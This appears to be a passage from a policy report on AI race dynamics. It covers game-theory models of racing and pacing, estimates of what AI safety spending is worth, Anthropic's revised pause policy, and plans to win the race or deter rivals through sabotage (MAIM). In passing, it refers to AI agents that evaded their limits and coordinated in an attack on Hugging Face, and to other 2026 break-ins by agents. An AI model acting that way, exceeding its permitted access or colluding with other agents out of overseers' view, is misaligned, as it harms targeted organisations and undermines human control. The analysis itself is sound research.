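- Extra profit growth if both race instead of pacing: (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5
- Extra profit growth from racing against a given rival: (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1

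If the hazard is below 0.5, the companies gain more from racing together than they lose from the risk, so a permanent agreement to pace can't last. Between 0.5 and 1, both would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 1, a company that has reached the limit of safe development gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows, so pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not. When the hazard rises during a race, an average-like figure called the "effective hazard" replaces the constant one.

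This contradicts Tan's result that a more dangerous technology does not discourage racing. The results differ because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader lowers the risk for everyone by slowing down, and its rival may respond by slowing too. For most of a long development period, this is more realistic than Tan's assumption.

The companies count only their own lost profits, which makes the result less reassuring than it looks. In this example, a hazard of 0.4 would lead to a permanent race, though it might be intolerable to everyone except shareholders. Pacing can also start too late, because if AI is already far beyond what safety work can handle, the leader would lose too much profit by waiting for safety to catch up. Faster progress in safety lowers both thresholds, because companies then give up less by staying within the safe limit.

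### Whether it helps to know a rival's progress

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh conclude that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Both can be right because information serves a different purpose in each model.

In the 2013 model, the teams choose their precautions once and have no agreement to keep, so a team that learns a rival is close only has more reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company paces only if the other does, so each needs to know when the other breaks the arrangement. If a company could hide new models for six months and the safe pace were half the maximum speed, it could race in secret and gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. In the middle range of hazards, pacing lasts only if companies can detect cheating quickly enough. Fudenberg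 and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could speed up detection.

Telling competitors how close they are is therefore risky when nothing restrains them, but checking that they are keeping to an agreed pace makes restraint possible. In practice, the same inspection may reveal both their progress and whether they are complying. Tan expects that reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race, since a leader that knows its rival is far from ready can afford to be careful. Near the end, monitoring could lead the side that is behind to rush out an unsafe system in desperation if it discovers that it is about to lose. Sharing the prize would make that less tempting. It would also help if inspectors reported only whether a developer was within the agreed limit, not how advanced its models were.

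### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The economist Li Gan quantifies the difference between racing and coordination in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). Gan models companies that each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The takeoff period runs from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

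| Case | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Three companies under a common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

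Under the common rule, all the companies spend the same share of their computing power on capability research, chosen to maximise their joint value. A company in the race accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the total hazard (the monthly hazards added together) by 8.3 percentage points. The common rule accepts the delay for a cut of just 0.25 points. Gan divides the racing figure into three parts:

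- Impatience, since later profits are worth less: 0.25
- The externality, since each of the three companies counts only a third of the hazard it creates: 0.5
- The contest for commercial leadership: 7.5

How much of the danger the contest explains depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he removes the externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. Each force increases the effect of the other, because a company that ignores most of the harm it does will take greater risks to win the prize.

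Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so none of them is a finding. He then assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and chose the strength of the contest to match. The model therefore can't test whether companies would race that hard. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on further assumptions, such as computing power doubling every six months.

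The most important assumption is that safety research works. In the model, a year of it cuts the later hazard by about 64%, so waiting is very valuable. If researchers learned nothing about safety in the extra time, delay would only prolong the danger, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule. The 69-month result also requires the companies to nearly stop capability research, giving it only 0.06% of computing power, and it leaves out what customers would lose from the delay.

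Gan also tried a lower chance of catastrophe under racing, 25%. The common rule still cuts that chance to about 4%, but the contest then accounts for 44% of the gap on average, less than the externality does. The size of the result is therefore less trustworthy than its direction, which is that competing companies will take too little time if more time makes AI safer.

### From companies to countries

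Bova and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan all describe companies. Tan describes states, as do Roussel and colleagues, while the teams in the 2013 model could be either. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, and some of the logic does apply to states, because a state with a small lead and a hostile rival has the same reason to cut corners on safety as a company does.

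The remedies work less well between states than between companies. A court can enforce a contract to share profits, and a regulator can demand a deposit, but no authority can do either to a superpower. Military advantage is also harder to share than money, because a state that gives half of it to its rival no longer has an advantage. Enmity may also be higher between states. Armstrong and colleagues limit enmity to 1, which rules out a government that would rather risk everyone's destruction than let its rival win.

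States are also not single players. Roussel and colleagues concede that a president facing an election may choose what helps this year, even if it harms the country later. Companies also race each other within each country, which affects how the country can use a lead. If the United States had a single developer, it could use some of its roughly seven-month lead over China to work on safety without losing first place. But the leading American companies are only a couple of months apart, and in the 2013 model the leader's safety depends on its lead over the nearest rival, foreign or domestic. America's lead over China therefore does little for safety unless something also restrains competition among American companies.

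### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Anthropic's policy on pausing offers a rare chance to compare these models with what a company did. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the next, more dangerous AI models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, both February 2026).

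The new condition is close to what the 2013 model predicts. The smaller a leader's lead, the fewer precautions it can take without being overtaken, so a company with a small lead can't credibly promise to stop. The timing also fits the model. A promise to pause barely constrains a company while its models are far from dangerous, but becomes a serious constraint as they approach the point where it would have to pause.

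One case can't confirm the model, however. Anthropic might have changed its policy for other reasons, such as deciding that the old thresholds were hard to measure. Taken literally, the model also predicts almost no precautions when leads are as short as they are now and there is any real enmity, yet Anthropic keeps its limits on biology research, which must annoy some customers. The model omits other pressures on developers, from customers who want reliable products, staff who might resign and governments that might regulate them. Competition seems to have weakened Anthropic's promises without removing its precautions.

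When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to pace itself, the heads of several rival companies supported him. This also fits the models, since a company that would lose by slowing down alone can still gain if everyone slows down together. But a leading company might also support a slowdown because it wants rules that keep out new competitors, as critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh suspect.

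A pause by one company could still reduce the risk. Gan calculates that if one of three companies cut its capability research almost to nothing, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. The same limit on all three would reduce the risk about four times as much, but 18 percentage points would be an enormous benefit if the danger were really that high. If the commercial prize were smaller than Gan assumes, however, the rivals would speed up in response to a modest slowdown by one company.

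## Jones's estimate of what AI safety is worth, and what a foreign rival does to it

The racing models explain why developers may take too few precautions, but not how much safety is worth buying. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to answer that question for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* His method resembles the one governments use to decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. His main estimate counts only the lives of people alive today. He also assumes that AI will arrive whatever anyone spends, and he leaves out foreign rivals.

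Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans cut back their economic activity in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%, giving up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year). Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade. Jones concedes that the comparison has many limits and that there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount to spend.

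### Effectiveness, risk and the value of a life

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). If the danger is one or two decades away, people could spread the payment over those years and spend 5–10% of their income annually. But that is the price of removing the whole risk, and money may remove only some of it. Jones therefore uses a formula with three factors:

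- Safety spending ÷ other consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He measures the value of life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With a risk of 1%, the formula gives:

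- 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP

### From 1.8% to 15.8%

In Jones's full model, each additional dollar of spending reduces the risk by less. In the baseline case, half of the 1% risk can't be removed at any price. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, a second year's GDP half of what was left of it, and so on. The danger arrives after ten years. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

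| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four-fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
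| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

When spending is more effective, the best amount to spend can be lower. If a year's GDP could eliminate four-fifths of the removable risk, the best share would fall to 12.5%, because less money would be enough.

Since every input is uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. The best share is zero when even the first dollar spent buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, which happens if the risk is very small or money hardly reduces it. Changing the baseline by assuming either a risk of 0.1% or spending that is one-fifth as effective is enough to bring the best share to zero.

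### Ten years counted as one

But the 15.8% figure fails a simple check. Giving up 15.8% of consumption for ten years would cost the average American about $88,000 (0.158 × 10 × $56,000). In return, their risk of death would fall by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the March 2025 version of the paper mistakenly counts ten years of sacrifice as one. With all ten years counted, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero, as it is in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5%. The rough figure of 1.8% becomes the total for the decade, or about 0.18% a year. The simulation average would also fall.

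The corrected model still justifies spending on safety if the risk over the decade is above roughly 2.4%. The optimal amount is 8.3% of GDP a year for a risk of 5% and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. Before the correction, a risk of 1% was enough to justify 15.8%. Evan Hubinger thinks the chance of extinction within ten years is above 10%, and anyone who agrees should want to spend a great deal. The superforecasters put the chance of a much smaller AI catastrophe at 2.13% by 2100, so anyone who trusts them should want to spend nothing, if the model is right about how much spending reduces the risk.

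### What the first billion dollars would buy

The model's estimate of how much risk spending can remove may well be wrong. In the baseline, spending 1% of a year's GDP, or about $290 billion, would eliminate less than 1% of the removable risk. That looks pessimistic for a field that has never had nearly that much money, because the first few billion would presumably go to the most promising work. But it could be optimistic if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, because more money might then produce only research that doesn't reduce the risk.

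A break-even calculation doesn't require guessing the whole curve. There are about 340 million Americans, so at $10 million each their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A $1 billion safety programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of them all dying by one in 3.4 million. A good programme could plausibly do that, but nobody can measure such a small change, and supporters of a bad programme could make the same claim. The calculation is a good argument for spending billions on the best available work, but a weak one for spending hundreds of billions before anyone knows what works.

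### What an ideal planner would give up

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach much higher figures in *The Economics of p(doom)* by asking a different question. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity at the moment when AI takes over running the economy. The economy then grows very fast if the AI's goals are right, and everyone dies if they are wrong. Unlike Jones, Growiec and Prettner allow for disasters that come decades later, for example because an AI that began with good goals can't correct them when circumstances change.

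With growth of 30% a year, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To remove two risks of 1% each, one immediate and one fifty years later, the planner would give up about 25%. These percentages are high partly because the imagined future is so rich. At that rate of growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so people who gave up 87.5% of it would be only about seven years behind. The figures are also for removing the risk completely, and Growiec and Prettner don't estimate whether any amount of spending could do that.

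Their results depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the rate they consider realistic, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for the boom. At a somewhat slower rate, the planner would accept up to 45%. Economists have estimated this rate from how people save and take ordinary risks, and it is doubtful that those choices are any guide to how much risk of extinction humanity should accept.

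### What developers spend now

Growiec and Prettner call the current underinvestment in safety "colossal", but the figures they cite are old. They report that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and that about 400 people were working on AI alignment in 2022.

Gan (2026) gives more recent figures in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to his study of racing companies. He reports Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing in the second quarter of that year, and at least 73% of its computing in the first half served purposes other than paying customers. If 6% of this non-customer computing went to safety, the company was spending about $240 million a quarter on it, or roughly $1 billion a year. This estimate is crude because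 the 6% relies on staff labelling one week's work as best they could, and the 73% includes free users as well as research.

Even so, one company may now spend about 20 times what the whole world spent on AI safety in 2020. That is still very little compared with the spending these models support. The corrected version of Jones's rough result, 0.18% of GDP, would be about $52 billion a year for the United States. The company's spending is also far below what Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for in 2024, which was for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

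### Adding a rival

A country that takes time over safety may let a less careful rival build superintelligence first. In an example invented for this report, country A builds it first with probability *q*, and otherwise country B does. The chance of catastrophe is *a* if A is first and *b* if B is first, so the total risk is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. If *q* is 0.7, *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, the total risk is 7% + 6% = 13%.

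Now suppose that A adopts a safety measure that cuts its own risk by *r* percentage points. B learns from A's work and cuts its risk by a fraction *k* of that amount. But the measure also delays A, which lowers its chance of being first by *d*. The total risk falls if:

- (*q* − *d*)*r* + (1 − *q* + *d*)*kr* > *d*(*b* − *a*)

The left side is the benefit of the measure, first if A wins and then if B wins. The right side is the extra danger from B winning more often. Suppose that a quick measure cuts A's risk by 3 points, that half of the improvement reaches B, and that A's chance of being first falls by 0.05:

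- Benefit if A wins: 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 points
- Benefit if B wins: 0.35 × 0.5 × 3 ≈ 0.53 points
- Extra danger from delay: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points

The total risk falls by about 2 points, from 13% to 11%. A slow measure that cuts A's risk by only 1 point, doesn't reach B and lowers A's chance of winning by 0.2 has the opposite effect:

| Case | *r* | *k* | *d* | *b* | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
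| Quick measure, shared | 3 points | 0.5 | 0.05 | 20% | 13% | 11.0% |
| Quick measure, not shared | 3 points | 0 | 0.05 | 20% | 13% | 11.6% |
| Slow measure, not shared | 1 point | 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 13% | 14.5% |
| Slow measure, equally careful rival | 1 point | 0 | 0.2 | 10% | 10% | 9.5% |

Sharing safety findings, even with a rival, is worthwhile because it raises *k*. It also gives A more time to be careful. If half the benefit reaches B, the 3-point measure lowers total risk as long as it reduces A's chance of winning by less than 22 percentage points. If none of the benefit reaches B, the limit is 16 points. But some safety findings also make AI more capable, and sharing those would help B catch up. Findings about failures are safer to share. A Chinese lab that reads the public report on the Hugging Face attack can learn how agents evaded their limits, but not much about how to build a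 better model.

The value of *d* favors measures that take little time. Stronger security and better monitoring of agents can proceed alongside development, whereas a compulsory six-month wait before release uses up most of a seven-month lead. A long delay can still be worth it, but only if it makes A's AI much safer.

Much of the case against delay also depends on the assumption that the rival is more reckless, which makes *b* − *a* positive. If both sides are equally careful, the right side of the inequality is zero, so any measure that makes A safer reduces the total risk, however long it takes. If B is more careful, falling behind itself reduces the risk. The known break-ins by AI agents in 2026 mostly involved American companies' models, which gives Americans some reason to doubt that their own *a* is much lower than *b*. This is weak evidence, though, because Chinese developers may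 have had incidents they never reported. People who fear rule by the rival as much as a loss of control can include that risk in *b*, but they then have to say how likely it is.

The example holds B's behaviour fixed, although a real rival might slow down when A does, or speed up.

### How large the safety tax is

Politicians who say that safety rules would make America lose the race are claiming that *d* is large. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of such rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These mostly require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

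Alexander guesses that such testing would cost a company about $25 million, or about 0.1% of the $25–75 billion needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would make the cost about ten times higher, or 1%. He expects that the next set of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, a 2% cost would reduce its effective lead to about 9.8 times.

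He equates a tenfold lead in computing power with one to two years. If every equal percentage gain in computing power is worth the same amount of time, his figures can be converted into delay:

| Added cost of training | Tenfold lead falls to | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2–4 weeks |
| 100% | 5 times | 4–7 months |

The second row assumes that he is wrong by a factor of ten, a possibility he considers himself. The third covers ten rules that each cost that much, which together would use up most or all of the seven-month American lead that Epoch AI measured. Alexander's estimate is therefore good evidence that the rules he describes are cheap, but it doesn't apply to every future rule. It is also little help in judging a rule that costs almost no money but forbids release for three months.

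Safety rules might even help America in the race. Alexander points out that rules on securing models make the models harder for Chinese spies to steal, and that chips with location tracking would be harder to smuggle. Modest rules might also prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher ones. He thinks chip exports matter far more. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that large-scale sales to China could shrink America's advantage in new computing power from about 30 times to less than 2 times. He also worries more about rules for the schools, hospitals and small firms that use AI, because China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster.

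The price of computing power can affect safety too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The safety tax in the model is high if better performance makes a system much harder to make safe. It is low or negative if customers insist on safety, as they might with self-driving cars.

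Cheaper chips might let identical developers double the computing power they use for both performance and safety. In one example from the model, performance and safety each grow with the square root of computing power. If a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by 0.5%, doubling both uses raises those odds by 19%. If it lowers them by 2%, doubling both cuts the odds by 29%. Cheaper chips therefore make the race safer when the loss is below 1% and more dangerous when it is above 1%. Nobody has measured where advanced AI falls, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to tax chips or subsidise them.

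Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because that developer can be careful and still win. A small subsidy can raise the risk, even if the recipient is somewhat more careful than its rivals.

### Who gives up the computing power

A safety measure doesn't have to slow capability research if its resources come from elsewhere. In Gan's model, a leading company at first devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers. He again borrows the assumption of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

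If the company raises the safety share to 14.8% by serving its customers less, the chance of catastrophe falls to 58% without delaying any new capability. If it concentrates the safety work early in the takeoff, when more danger lies ahead, the chance falls to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had, or about two months' worth. If the initial risk is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

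Taking the computing power from capability research delays the end of the takeoff only slightly, by about three days for each percentage point at first and just over a month for ten points. Customers can lose fewer services this way than if the computing power came from elsewhere. Gan finds that they do when research uses more than about 64% of a company's computing power, which may well be true of Anthropic, based on its 2026 accounts.

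That comparison could change with a close rival. Gan includes the rival only as a deadline that allows up to 12 months' delay. In terms of the two-country example, *d* stays near zero if the computing power is taken from customers, but not if it is taken from research. However, customers' payments also finance the next generation of chips, and Gan assumes that the supply of computing power is fixed. The figures also assume, as his racing model does, that safety research works. They are therefore a reason to look beyond capability research for safety funding, but not a forecast of how much risk that funding would remove.

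### Why each country pays too little

A government that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, but people everywhere share the benefit. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and prevents expected losses of $6 billion in country A, $6 billion in country B and $12 billion elsewhere. It is worth more than twice its cost, yet neither A nor B gains by paying for it alone. Each would prefer the other to pay. Sharing the findings makes the programme more valuable to the world, but also makes it easier for B to contribute nothing.

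Small countries have the strongest reason to let others pay. At the same value per life, a $1 billion programme breaks even for a country of 5 million people only if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by one in 50,000, compared with one in 3.4 million for the United States. Even the American calculation omits future generations and most people alive today, since Americans are only about 4% of the world's population.

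Still, if the risk is as high as many AI researchers believe, the United States has enough at stake to justify spending much more on safety by itself. The benefit to other countries therefore can't fully explain why it hasn't. Politicians may doubt the risk, or expect voters to blame them for the cost before anyone sees a benefit. Companies also impose risks on other people, and Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. A country that introduced such a tax alone would make computing power more expensive for its own developers than for a rival's. Jensen and colleagues note that states may regulate too little for this reason.

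Growiec and Prettner go further and say that coordination inside the United States would fail if China and others did not cooperate. That is too pessimistic for measures that are quick and easy to copy. In the two-country example, A reduces the total risk from 13% to 11% without any promise from B.

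## Plans to win the race or to deter the rival

Besides making its own AI safer, a government that fears a careless or hostile rival could try to get so far ahead that the rival no longer matters, or it could threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Both strategies assume that the United States and China will compete, and their supporters doubt that the two countries would keep a promise to stop.

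### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known plan for winning in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a series of essays. Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first. The case for such a programme has four premises:

- **Superintelligence is near.** Aschenbrenner thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected it to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would soon follow.
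- **The first country to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage.** He wrote that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".
- **A lead buys time for safety.** A country that is well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do extra safety work, then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.
- **A democratic winner is better.** An authoritarian winner might use superintelligence to make its rule permanent.

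If all four are true, holding back looks irresponsible, because the more careful country would lose both its security and its chance to make the technology safe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing but add two points in its favour. Racing could lead to cures for diseases sooner, if the AI works as intended. Safety researchers may need very capable models to study and to help with their work, in which case slower AI development would also slow safety research.

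### What would make a lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that is enough for "complete world domination". Having the best AI model doesn't guarantee that. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) say that the leader's military power must also jump so quickly that its rival can't catch up or interfere in time, and that the leader must be able to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

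The jump may never happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A country with level-30 AI might easily dominate one with level-15 AI, but not one with level-29 AI. A seven-month lead would therefore be decisive only if AI were improving extraordinarily fast. Even then, factories would need time to turn the new designs into weapons.

Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI might locate submarines, track mobile missile launchers or create an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues in his essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks that countermeasures could defeat even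 weapons designed by a superintelligence.

A calculation supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and AI gives an attacker a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all (0.99¹⁰⁰), and on average one launcher survives. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk a major American city to do so. The calculation would be less reassuring if a single breakthrough exposed every launcher at once, but the attacker could not rehearse the full strike to check that it would work.

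Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives little support to Aschenbrenner's plan, which works only if the advantage is real. Not knowing what superintelligence could do isn't evidence that it would provide that advantage.

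A smaller advantage is more plausible. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "subnuclear dominance" and give the example of a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure. Such a weapon would be very valuable, but the country that had it still couldn't dictate terms to a rival able to destroy its cities. Aschenbrenner's plan to impose a safety regime after winning would then require the loser's consent, much as an agreement before the race would.

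### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reject the commission's proposal because they think China would not wait for it to succeed. Satellites could easily spot the project's data centres, and many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. Beijing would also see a superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether or not the Americans kept control of it.

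They propose to turn that reaction into a standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each state threatens to disable any rival project that makes a bid for dominance, so nobody gains by trying. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
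3. Openly use cyberattacks against data centres or their power plants.
4. Attack those sites physically, for example with missiles.
5. Attack many data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step is probably unnecessary. In their view, MAIM already describes the two countries' position, and states would only have to recognise it.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack knows that the attack has happened, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival finishes building the AI, so it must decide on incomplete evidence. A country that succeeds might also become the next target. For example, if China set American development back by eight months, it would erase the roughly seven-month American lead and pull ahead.

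### What the threat of sabotage requires

States can only deter projects they know about. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to be easy, since a flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let a state watch most companies. They also hope that AI inspectors could one day check a site and report only whether it was breaking the rules. But OpenAI itself was slow to realise that its agents were working together before the attack on Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence service could easily misjudge what a company has built.

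The targets must also be within reach. Data centres above ground can't currently withstand hypersonic missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry more that cyberattacks will become useless. AI could find and fix weaknesses in a project's software, and even states at war have rarely done severe, targeted damage by hacking. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. Better algorithms and training spread over many sites could also eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

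Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even if defences improve, a rival could still bribe insiders, sabotage a site during construction or threaten something else. They accept that the standoff can't last for decades. They want states to use the time to agree on inspections, and eventually to develop superintelligence slowly under international supervision. Deterrence would therefore only postpone the need for an agreement.

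Agreed red lines may be the hardest condition to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave ordinary AI services alone and act against "destabilizing" projects, especially those in which AI does AI research without human help. But AI is likely to take over that research gradually. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, and it is unclear whether a rival should act at 50%, at 90% or only when the supervision ends. A company may also use the same data centre for research and for customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself lists defining thresholds among its "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution.

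Even with a clear line, both governments must understand the threat the same way and keep any conflict limited. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states announce the steps of the escalation ladder in advance and build data centres far from cities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that MAIM could work only if leaders already believed in it. A government that didn't think superintelligence was dangerous would not expect anyone to attack its data centres, and might treat an attack as the start of a war.

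Secrecy causes another problem, because a state that mistakes sabotage for a software fault has no reason to change its behaviour. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides sabotage and avoids a diplomatic crisis. But a state could also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate. Hugging Face waited days to learn who had attacked it, but two governments expecting sabotage might be less patient.

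### Being overtaken

Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win the race and that nothing guarantees that side will be the United States.

Theft makes a lead especially fragile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies reach only level 2 or 3, while stopping a determined operation by a major state requires level 5. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could wipe out much of a lead that cost billions of dollars. The original Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union despite extreme security. Stricter security also has a drawback, because removing foreign researchers would send many of them to work elsewhere.

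Katzke and Futerman present this as a dilemma. If foreign spies can get into the American project, China can keep up, and the United States has little lead to use for safety work. If they can't, China has a stronger reason to attack the project, and the United States may not get the chance to use its lead.

MAIM makes losing less likely because it discourages both sides from trying for dominance. However, a state that held back because of the threat could still fall behind a rival that hid its work. Fear of a secret project would give both countries a reason to prepare one of their own.

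### A war before anyone wins

The belief that superintelligence would be decisive gives the country that is behind a reason to attack early. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the first premise of this reasoning is that China expects near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. American writers have given Beijing some grounds for that expectation. In 2024 Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

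Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- **China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do.** But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race against it.
- **The project stays secret.** This is unlikely, because it would need enormous amounts of electricity and equipment, and researchers would disappear from public view.
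- **China thinks it can win.** In that case the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

They also cite a war game about advanced AI in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. The game shows that the reasoning that leads to war is easy to follow, but players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, so it doesn't show that real leaders would act on that reasoning.

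The historical evidence is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't go ahead. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would be far more dangerous for the attacker.

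Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing. They note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not destroy the programme. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over a change in the military balance during the Cuban missile crisis. They think leaders would be most likely to take such a risk if AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to lead to war.

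Even if Fearon is right that AI can't disarm a nuclear power, the belief that it can might start a war that nobody planned. A state that thinks its missiles have become easy to find has less time to decide whether a warning is real. It might put them on higher alert or let a computer decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to retaliate, is a precedent.

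In an essay for the same Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps instead argues that the main danger is the long period before AGI when nobody knows what it will be able to do, so faster development could make the world more stable. This is a good argument against leaving rivals guessing for years, as MAIM could. But a fast race would also give governments less time to correct their guesses, and the uncertainty might end with one side about to win.

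### Gambling with control

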